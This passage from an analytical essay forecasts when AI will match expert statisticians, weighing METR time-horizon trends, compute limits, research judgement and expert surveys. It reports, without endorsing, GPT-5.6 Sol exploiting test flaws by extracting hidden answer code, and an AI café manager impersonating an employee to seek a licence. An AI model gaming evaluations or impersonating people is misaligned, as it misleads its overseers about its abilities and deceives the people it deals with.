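Making the task five times as long delays the date by only 7 to 15 months, because growth is exponential, so anyone who expects the trend to continue doesn't need to know exactly how long a task an expert statistician can handle. METR's 2025 projection was slower. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that METR expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from the March 2026 figure, even the 196-day rate reaches that horizon around the start of 2028. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) likewise found by March that her January forecast for the end of 2026 was too low.

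All these dates assume a constant doubling time. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the seven doublings would end in December 2027 instead of mid-2028. If each took 20% longer than the one before, they would end in mid-2030. AI would reach the threshold as late as 2050 only if each doubling took nearly 80% longer than the one before.

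Progress may slow somewhat. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, attributes the recent speed to *reinforcement learning*, training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Companies could increase their spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The essay argues that once it is a large share, progress will probably return to a slower pace, in 2026 or 2027. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's forecasting group, also expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in later years. If AI hasn't reached a threshold by the early 2030s, the wait could therefore be much longer than the table suggests.

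### How far the projection carries over to statistics

METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its January task set. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on just five and estimated the times for the rest. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model before it. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's horizon could be from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored those attempts.

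An error in the starting point moves the date less than an error in the growth rate, which affects every doubling. Even the gap between 11 and 270 hours is only about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half at four months each. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been due to measurement error. The growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. In the January update, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on the new task set and 109 days on the old one.

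The human times are uncertain too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they come from a small and unrepresentative group. METR notes that its testers are new to each task, so someone who knew the project would need less time. Naam says the difference could be as much as tenfold, which would add 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at one doubling every four months.

A more serious limit for statistics is that nearly all the tasks involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but horizons of very different lengths. If the horizon for statistical work were a hundred times shorter than for software, it would need 6.6 more doublings, which take a little over two years at four months each. The horizon for statistical work could also be longer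 than for software. Suppose a research-level proof takes a specialist five weeks, or 200 hours. The software trend reaches 200 hours in mid-2027 at the four-month rate, but ProofCouncil solved nine of First Proof's ten problems in October 2026, so the projection was probably too slow for milestone A.

Success half the time is also a low bar for an expert, and a model's chance of success varies even among tasks of similar length. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would not have helped with many of its failures. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, but its curve gives a rough estimate. Mythos Preview's horizons of 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80% fit a rule in which the odds of success equal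 16 hours divided by the length of the task. The odds are 1 to 1 at 16 hours, 4 to 1 at four hours and 99 to 1, or 99% success, at about ten minutes. If the curve keeps its shape, 99% success on year-long tasks would take about 13.6 doublings, ending in mid-2029 at the fastest rate and mid-2033 at the slowest.

Naam's main objection is that METR's tests are too tidy, with clear instructions and answers scored by a computer. He calculates that on the real work of AI companies, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the horizon would have to double almost 13 times to reach a working year. That would happen in early 2031 if each doubling took four months and in autumn 2033 if each took 196 days, so a low starting point alone does not delay the date to 2050. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80%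 horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projections based on METR's trend imply.

Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, estimates that agents completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours in October. In March, they completed only 23% of tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, roughly in line with METR's long-run trend. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the mix of tasks may have changed as researchers gave better agents harder work. Still, the range of tasks agents sometimes complete may be growing faster than the range they complete reliably. An analyst whose results guide medical treatment needs to be reliable, so Naam's figures are the better guide to milestone B.

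METR has begun to test models on much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test is close to a statistician's work, because it requires deciding what to measure and which results would be informative.

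Even a reliable horizon of several years would not mean that AI had reached milestone C, because a discovery can be important without taking long to carry out. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data and recalculating the result. A programmer can write it in minutes, but the hard part was seeing that it would work for a wide range of problems. METR's trend is therefore good evidence about proofs and the coding and calculation in an applied analysis, but it doesn't measure the choice of problem.

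### Work that a computer can check

A second argument for an early date is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result, as it can in much statistical work. During training, automatic checks let a company reward a model for millions of successful attempts without paying people to mark them. Once the model is in use, they let it test its own answer, find errors and try again.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how large the effect can be in software. Its author, a safety researcher, gave AI agents two programming projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. With an hour or two of written guidance, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, though the code was poor. He estimates that the 50% horizon on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas is about 20 times as long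 as on METR's tasks, up from his previous estimate of four times. Agents still make bad decisions on such tasks, but tests expose the mistakes and the agents can correct them. He thinks this is also why the doubling time on these tasks is shrinking, since an agent that recovers from every error could in principle keep working indefinitely.

Statisticians have several checks of this kind. Software can verify a proof written in a formal language. Statisticians can compare predictions with data that were not used to fit the model, and they can test a new method by simulation. For example, if a system invents a new 95% confidence interval, it can generate 10,000 artificial datasets with a known true value, calculate the interval for each and count how many intervals contain that value. If the method is correct, about 95% of them should. The simulation error is only about 0.2 percentage points,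 so a result of 94% would be clearly too low.

Such a check needs no laboratory work and may take minutes. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, which an AI system can't speed up, but somebody developing a statistical method can try a thousand variations in the same time. This supports an early date for milestone A and for the part of C that consists of inventing and testing methods. The case is weaker for milestone B, because the data may come from a medical trial that takes five years, and the analyst may have to ask how they were collected.

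Checks can also miss errors. A simulation tests a method only under the conditions somebody chose, so a system could pass by performing well under those conditions and badly elsewhere, much as GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in METR's tests. A simulation also can't show that a method estimates the wrong quantity, because an interval may have perfect coverage for a number that doesn't answer the question.

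The Redwood post therefore distinguishes between tasks that an AI can easily check for itself, tasks that only a trainer can check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. In statistics, formal proofs belong to the first group. Benchmark analyses with a hidden answer key, such as those in P-Bench, belong to the second, because the trainer has the key and the AI does not. Choosing a research problem belongs to the third. The author thinks performance drops most between the first group and the second. If he is right, rapid progress on proofs is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve at applied analysis, even where a benchmark can score both.

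He also found that the agents' poor judgement was the main obstacle when he tried to automate small research projects. They made bad choices or approved work that wasn't good. His tentative explanation is that judgement comes mostly from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Pretraining improves perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. He wrote in early 2026 that, at the current rate, research judgement as good as that of top human experts seemed at least several years away. His view is good evidence against a very early date for milestone C, because he had just moved his forecasts earlier.

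The AI Futures Project's August update cites some evidence on the other side. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at research judgement. But the tasks had checkable answers, so they may be a better test of predicting which experiment will work than of finding a question worth asking.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The third argument is that if AI makes AI research faster, better systems will arrive sooner and speed up research again. This feedback loop isn't specific to statistics. If it were strong enough, it would improve judgement along with everything else, so this is the only argument for an early date that applies to all three milestones, though it is also the least certain.

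The AI Futures Project has the most detailed forecast of this kind. It begins with the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A later stage is *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. An automated coder needn't know much statistics, but top-expert-dominating AI would include most or all of milestone C.

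In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as they had thought. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, from his forecast. No measurement determines the threshold, so a large part of the forecast depends on his judgement.

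The August update adds two methods meant to reduce this dependence. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level the forecasters think an automated coder would bring. The other, which they prefer, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

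The starting value is again hard to measure. A METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4 in an internal survey. Starting Kokotajlo's calculation at 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting it at 4 moves the date to autumn 2027.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for more confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland and Brendan Halstead both adjust the model's results towards later dates to allow for mistakes and unknown obstacles. Halstead's model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90%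 by January 2035, but he lowers these to 60% and 80%, so even this early forecast leaves a 20% chance that it arrives later or never. In an earlier exchange published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland called his biggest difference from Kokotajlo "pure vibes-level". Progress in coding agents makes Kokotajlo feel that an automated coder will arrive in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

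The best outside evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own index of test scores. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that number very uncertain. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

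That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on some points. Progress could also be faster than the conclusion implies, since automating more of the research could speed it up further.

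Employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company would not progress 12 times as fast, because the slowest parts of the work would limit overall progress. If AI made half of all research work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would take about 54% of the original time, making it about 1.8 times as fast. To make the whole 10 times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work.

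According to OpenAI, its agents succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 58% for analytical tasks, the category closest to statistics, and reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found the same weaknesses in their agents' papers.

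For the loop to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. METR tested something close to this using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over about two years, people had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models the already improved program and up to $10,000 per attempt. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made it about 1% and 1.5% faster. People had needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1%, so the models were competitive only on small budgets. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original. Newer models may do better, and one heavily optimised program is a hard test. But these models found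 few improvements after people had found the easy ones, and a self-sustaining loop would require AI to keep finding them.

The Redwood author, who had seen the large software projects succeed, put the probability of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. If companies or governments slow development, the actual dates will be later than forecast, even if the forecasters are right about the technology.

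## Testing the reasons to expect a late date

A forecaster can accept all of AI's achievements so far and still expect milestone C to take until 2050. Sceptics argue that data alone can't answer some questions, that research judgement is hard to train, that test scores overstate how much useful work AI can do, that AI copes badly with new problems, that computing power will grow more slowly, and that institutions won't hand important decisions to machines. Most of these arguments support a delay of at most a few years. The ones about judgement and new problems could justify a delay of decades, but probably only if growth in computing power also slowed.

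### Questions that data cannot settle

Statistics has limits that no amount of intelligence removes. Suppose a health agency tests a large sample of people for a disease, and 14% test positive. If the test is right for 95% of people with the disease and 95% of those without it, then 10% of the population has the disease. True positives account for 9.5 of the 14 percentage points, and false positives for the other 4.5. But if the test is right for only 90% of each group, then only 5% of the population has the disease, with true positives accounting for 4.5 points and false positives for 9.5.

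Testing a million more people would make the 14% figure more precise but wouldn't show which prevalence is right. Sosa and Betancourt prove that this happens whenever two possible states of the world would produce the same data but have different answers. An estimation method uses only the data, so it gives the same estimates in both cases. If its estimate approaches 10% as the sample grows, it will do so even when the truth is 5%.

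The agency needs a different kind of information, which it could get by trying the test on people doctors have confirmed to be healthy. If 5% of them test positive, and the test catches at least 90% of real cases, the prevalence must be between 9.5% and 10.6%. Missing data cause the same difficulty. If 60% of people answer a survey and half of them say yes, the share in the whole population could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. An analyst can narrow that range only by learning more about the people who didn't reply or making an assumption about them.

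The limit applies equally to human experts, so the argument gives no reason, by itself, to expect a late date. A statistician deals with the 14% by asking for a validation study or by stating an assumption, and an AI system could do either. Sosa and Betancourt accept that future AI systems may contribute to every part of the reasoning that connects data to a conclusion. The limit does matter for the test of milestone B, because the test includes questions of this kind and a system that confidently reported 10% would fail.

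### Judgement that is slow to train

Quick automatic checks help AI learn programming and proof, but no such checks exist for deciding which assumption is reasonable or which question is worth asking. Rob Wiblin gives the example of a company's strategy in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July. The strategy's results take months or years to appear, and even then nobody may know whether the decision was right.

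Choosing a research problem in statistics is an extreme case, because statisticians may need five years to find out whether a new method is useful. Experts' judgments also differ. The PhD-level reviewers in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* agreed only weakly about which analyses had serious errors, so a model trained on one reviewer's verdicts would partly be learning that reviewer's taste.

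If judgement is this hard to train, AI may take over routine work, such as analysing website experiments, and leave the bigger questions to people. Some statisticians already work this way. Frank Harrell reports in *Thoughts About the Roles of AI for Statistics* (2026) that AI has served him well as a mathematical assistant and a critic. He finds that it works for programming when he specifies what the program should do and tests the result thoroughly.

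Anthropic has tried to measure AI's research judgement directly. Wiblin reports that it chose cases where its researchers thought they had taken a wrong direction, and Claude Mythos suggested a better one 64% of the time. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, it did so only 20% of the time. If those rates held generally, researchers would have to go wrong in over two-thirds of their decisions for the model's suggestions to be better than theirs more than half the time. AI models also judged the suggestions, although they could see how each direction had turned out. The result suggests that AI can offer a useful second opinion but can't yet replace the researcher.

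Some feedback on research judgement exists, though it is scarce. Decades of journals record which methods statisticians adopted and which they ignored, so a company could train a model to predict a paper's influence from what people knew when it appeared. This would partly reward the model for following fashion, but human researchers learn from the same record. Training on tasks with clear answers may also improve a model's judgement on other tasks. Wiblin considers the size of this effect one of the biggest open questions in AI forecasting and knows of no published measurement of it.

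Slow feedback justifies expecting a delay of up to about a decade for milestone C, and a longer one only if judgement hardly improves or something else slows progress too. There is no standard measure of judgement, but suppose it improves at a third of the speed of METR's trend, the slow end of the Redwood author's estimate for pretraining. It would then double once a year instead of every four months. If it had 13 doublings to go from October 2026, about as many as Naam's figures imply for OpenAI's everyday work, it would complete them in autumn 2039, almost nine years later than at the four-month rate.

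### Test scores that run ahead of useful work

AI does much better at well-defined tasks than at whole jobs. OpenAI's GDPval test uses tasks from 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years of experience. When it appeared in September 2025, the best models beat the human answers about 40% of the time. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the human answer to one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but it may be exaggerated because people graded the original answers and AI models graded the later ones.

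AI has done much worse when asked to run something. Andon Labs, a company that lets AI manage real businesses, put one system in charge of a café in Stockholm. The system hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no way to cook them, and twice impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence. The café sold about $10,000 of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Many cafés with human managers fail too, so the loss alone is weak evidence. On AA-Briefcase, a new test in which each task is about a month of office work, Fable fully completed only about 3% of the tasks.

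Simple arithmetic explains part of the gap. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 84% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 in only 3% of attempts. If it improves to 97% on each, it will meet all 20 in 54% of attempts. A model can therefore look expert on every part of an analysis and nearly always fail at the whole, yet a moderate improvement on the parts can quickly close much of the gap.

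Output also grows faster than the progress it produces. Wiblin cites Anthropic's claim that each employee ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. METR estimates that the company's progress sped up only 1.9-fold, though the two periods don't match exactly. Similarly, an agent that runs a thousand regressions overnight saves little time if a statistician must still work out which one answers the client's question.

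AI is improving at messy work too. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending machine business that a model starts with $500, the best models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The test's creators think a good human player would make over $60,000. Another year of tenfold growth would take the models past that, but the simulation resembles a computer game, and success in it may not carry over to a real business. Wiblin points out that nobody knows whether the gap between tidy and messy tasks is growing or shrinking. The evidence so far supports a delay of years for milestone B, consistent with the 2031 to 2033 dates that follow from Naam's low starting point.

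### Problems unlike anything in the training data

People learn from far less data than AI models do. A doctoral student may read a few hundred papers, while a language model trains on a large share of all published text. Sceptics conclude that AI will fail where it has no past examples to learn from, as in new research. They often cite driverless cars. After many years of development, companies still limit where the cars operate and keep people on hand to help. If the sceptics are right, more training on existing work won't produce a top researcher. That would require a new way for machines to learn, and nobody can say when one will be found.

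Sceptics have already revised some predictions of this kind. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Other commentators had said that AI couldn't do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable or could keep learning after training. As far as Wiblin can tell, nobody had solved these problems when agents became useful, and companies had just used more data and computing power. This is a good reason not to assume that a missing ability will stop progress. But Karpathy changed his mind about programming, where results are easy to check, so his reversal is weaker evidence about research.

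How an analyst learned statistics is a separate matter from how well the analyst handles a small dataset. An AI system can fit the same model as a human expert to results from 40 patients. The uncertainty in the answer depends on the patients and the assumptions, not on how much text the system needed to learn statistics. Slow learning is a bigger handicap when the analyst must learn something nobody has written down, such as how staff at one hospital usually record a diagnosis.

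Coming up with a new idea is the hardest case. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The model listed possible approaches, worked through them one by one, and succeeded with a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Most mathematicians thought the conjecture was true, so few had tried to disprove it, and one who started on the same approach gave up because it was so laborious. Wiblin regards the result as ambiguous evidence. Nobody knows how many other problems the company tried, and he would be more impressed by a sudden insight that changed how people saw a problem.

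Yet he also notes that human mathematicians usually work by applying familiar tools to new problems. Important statistical methods can come from this too. Efron, for example, presented the bootstrap as another look at an older method, the jackknife. AI's broad knowledge is a large advantage if top research is mostly skilful recombination, but milestone C could be delayed by decades if such research depends on insight that current training doesn't produce. The evidence is too thin to rule out either possibility. The argument matters much less for milestone A, since AI systems already prove theorems that nobody has published.

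### Slower growth in computing power

AI has improved largely because companies have trained models with exponentially more computing power. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, expects this source of progress to become about half as important. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online discussion of his essays, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thinks companies can still increase reinforcement learning about a hundredfold before the easy gains end.

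Ord also argues that improving a model through reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with an early reasoning model. Letting the model think with 100 times as much compute raised its score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for training raised it from about 33% to only 66%. At that rate, training would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from longer thinking. If companies rely on longer thinking instead, they pay for the extra compute every time somebody uses the model.

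Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counters in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that these costs fall quickly. In April 2025, a model needed 43 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce) to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, a newer model needed only 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year, so a task that costs $50,000 at first could cost $500 two years later. It also considers the 10,000-fold estimate fragile, because it depends on a few points from charts without numbers on one axis, and training methods have probably improved since.

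AI also still costs far less than people. Wiblin argued in January that it was becoming uneconomical, but he changed his mind after Redwood Research found that successful AI runs on METR's tasks cost about 3% as much as paying a person. A company could spend about 30 times as much on each task before a person became cheaper.

A shortage of chips is a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. AI companies have grown partly by buying chips that would otherwise have gone into phones, computers and games. Wiblin expects them to use a huge fraction of the world's chips and memory by 2030, after which they can't expand this way. The number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. Money could run short too. He estimates that the industry will invest about $600 billion in 2026 and will need similar annual revenue to earn a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic together were on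 course for annualized revenue of just over $200 billion by December.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much such a slowdown would matter. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Researchers improve A by running experiments, which need compute E, but ideas get harder to find as A rises:

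Y = F(A × C), and the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β

A can grow at a steady rate only if A^β rises as fast as E^λ, so its growth rate is then λ/β times that of E. If training and experiments take constant shares of all research compute, and F is a power law, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute then doubles the horizon's doubling time.

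Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but use the same algorithms. The predicted relationship fitted well over about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened slightly at the top, and they don't consider the evidence decisive. They then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. With these projections, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than the simple trend implies. Longer tasks and higher success rates are delayed more because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown begins.

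They assumed that the horizon had been doubling every seven months, but it has since grown faster. If it doubles every four months from March 2026, the 50% horizon reaches one working month in spring 2027, before the slowdown begins. The same reasoning gives the dates below for harder targets, assuming METR's slow long-run rate of 196 days per doubling until the end of 2028. In the last column, companies stop increasing their spending on compute after 2028, so compute grows only because its price falls by about 30% a year, the average that Wiblin gives for the past decade. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI, compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so both would then double about every 23 months.

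| Target: tasks of one working year | Trend continues | Compute growth halves after 2028 | Compute spending stops growing after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success on METR's tests | start of 2031 | start of 2033 | spring 2036 |
| 99% success on METR's tests | mid-2033 | start of 2038 | spring 2045 |
| 80% success on OpenAI's real work, from Naam's estimate | autumn 2033 | spring 2038 | end of 2045 |

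If growth halves, the dates move back by two to five years. Dates in the 2040s require spending to stop growing completely, along with either a very high standard of reliability or a low starting point. The dates in the last column could still be too early, because compute has recently become more expensive. The rent for one older AI chip rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. They could also be too late, because the model assumes that only compute limits the discovery of better algorithms, which rules out any help from AI systems that do research. Slower growth in compute therefore supports a delay of years, but Ord doesn't infer a date near 2050 from it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, he says he thinks transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, is likely a decade away.

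### Accountability and trust

Rules on accountability could delay the use of AI for decades, but milestone C concerns capability. Sosa and Betancourt propose, for example, that each important analysis carry a record of who is responsible and what part AI played. A forecaster can, without contradiction, expect AI to reach the milestone in 2035 and no hospital to rely on an AI statistician before 2050.

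Distrust could still slow the growth of AI capability indirectly. If clients refuse to share their data or let AI question their staff, companies will have less experience to use in training applied judgement. Governments could also restrict AI development. Wiblin reports that more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for an international effort to find ways of managing its speed. In the July interview, Ord said that a ban on superintelligence and a US-China treaty were both possible. A two-year pause would delay the milestone by about two years, so restrictions alone would justify a median of 2050 only if they were strict, international and likely to last into the 2040s.

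### What a 2050 median would require

The arguments about judgement and compute make a much stronger case for a late date together. In the earlier example, judgement needs 13 doublings at one a year and reaches expert level in autumn 2039. If growth in compute halves after 2028 and improvement in judgement slows in proportion, each later doubling takes two years, and the date moves to mid-2050. A forecaster can therefore arrive at 2050 by assuming that AI's judgement is far below an expert's, that it improves at a third of the speed of AI overall, that growth in compute halves, and that AI doesn't speed up its own development enough to compensate.

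The date depends heavily on the last assumption. In Wiblin's cautious scenario, a company automates all its research but the pace of progress only doubles, because experiments still have to wait for compute. If that happened at the start of 2030, judgement would again double once a year. Even this weak feedback loop would bring the milestone forward by ten years, to spring 2040.

A forecaster with a median of 2050 must also think these conditions are likely enough. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that judgement improves slowly, an 80% chance that compute slows if judgement does improve slowly, and an 80% chance that automated research fails to compensate if both happen. The chance of all three is then 51%, just enough for a median of 2050. If she lowers each chance to 70%, the combined chance falls to 34% and her median comes earlier. Her median returns to about 2050 if she adds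 a 25% chance of some other long obstacle, such as a lasting ban or a missing idea that nobody finds.

A median of 2050 for milestone C is therefore defensible, but it requires either high confidence that progress will slow in several areas or a substantial chance of an obstacle that nobody can yet measure. The case for slower growth in compute is fairly good. The case for slow progress in judgement depends on how far training on checkable tasks carries over to research, which outsiders can't measure. In *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, a set of notes first written for his doctoral students in econometrics, Andrews (2026) expects AI to change how economists do research but says he is very unsure where its capabilities will end up.

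## Reading the expert surveys whose medians fall near mid-century

None of the large surveys of AI researchers includes a question about expert statisticians. To use these surveys' medians for milestone C, a forecaster has to work out whether the broader events they cover would come before or after it. Respondents' answers also shift by decades with the wording of the question.

### The surveys and their medians

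The longest series of surveys began in 2016, when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 answered (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). AI Impacts, a group that studies when advanced AI will arrive, repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Almost all the questions stayed the same between 2016 and 2023 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results.

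AI Impacts collected the latest survey responses in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading outlets. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people it had invited by mistake.

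The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has run two other projects. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts and superforecasters (people chosen for an excellent record on earlier questions). It now surveys a standing group every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives LEAP's answers from April and May 2026.

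| When asked | Who answered | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 machine learning researchers (21% of those invited) | HLMI | 2061 |
| 2016 | A subset of the same researchers | FAOL | 2138 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | HLMI | 2059 |
| 2022 | 12 to 15 experts in the tournament | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | about 2056 |
| 2022 | 27 to 32 superforecasters in the tournament | The same | about 2077 |
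| October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers (10% of those invited replied) | HLMI | 2042 |
| December 2024 | Researchers in the same survey | FAOL | 2098 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP's AI experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100 | 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP's superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

The tournament's forecasters gave probabilities for fixed years, so its two median years are estimates. The experts gave 45.5% by 2050 and 85% by 2100, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% in about 2056. The superforecasters gave 20.5% and 74.8% for the same years.

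Only the HLMI dates form a series. The median wait fell by 27 years, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024. Eight of those years passed between the surveys, and the forecast date moved 19 years earlier. LEAP's date of 2050 is later than the 2042 date from AI Impacts' survey, although LEAP asked its question more than a year afterwards. LEAP surveyed different people about a different event, so its later date doesn't show that experts became more cautious.

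Experts were also forecasting dates near 2050 before today's AI systems existed. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists seven small surveys from 2009 to 2013, with between 21 and 72 participants each and medians from 2035 to 2050. Some of them used a much easier milestone than recent surveys do. In one definition that Grace and colleagues quote, a machine only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person. A recent forecast of 2050 for a much harder milestone therefore doesn't confirm an earlier forecast of 2050 for that one.

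Forecasts for an easier milestone can be much nearer. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had written AI papers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, says that 22% thought such a system already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The median answer is therefore about 2029 to 2031, some twenty years before LEAP's. The sample is small, and respondents chose a period instead of giving probabilities, but the easier definition probably accounts for much of the difference.

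### What each event requires

HLMI covers every task, so read literally it includes all the work of the best statistician alive and all physical work, such as nursing and plumbing. FAOL requires only that, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers, even if nobody has built them yet and no employer uses them.

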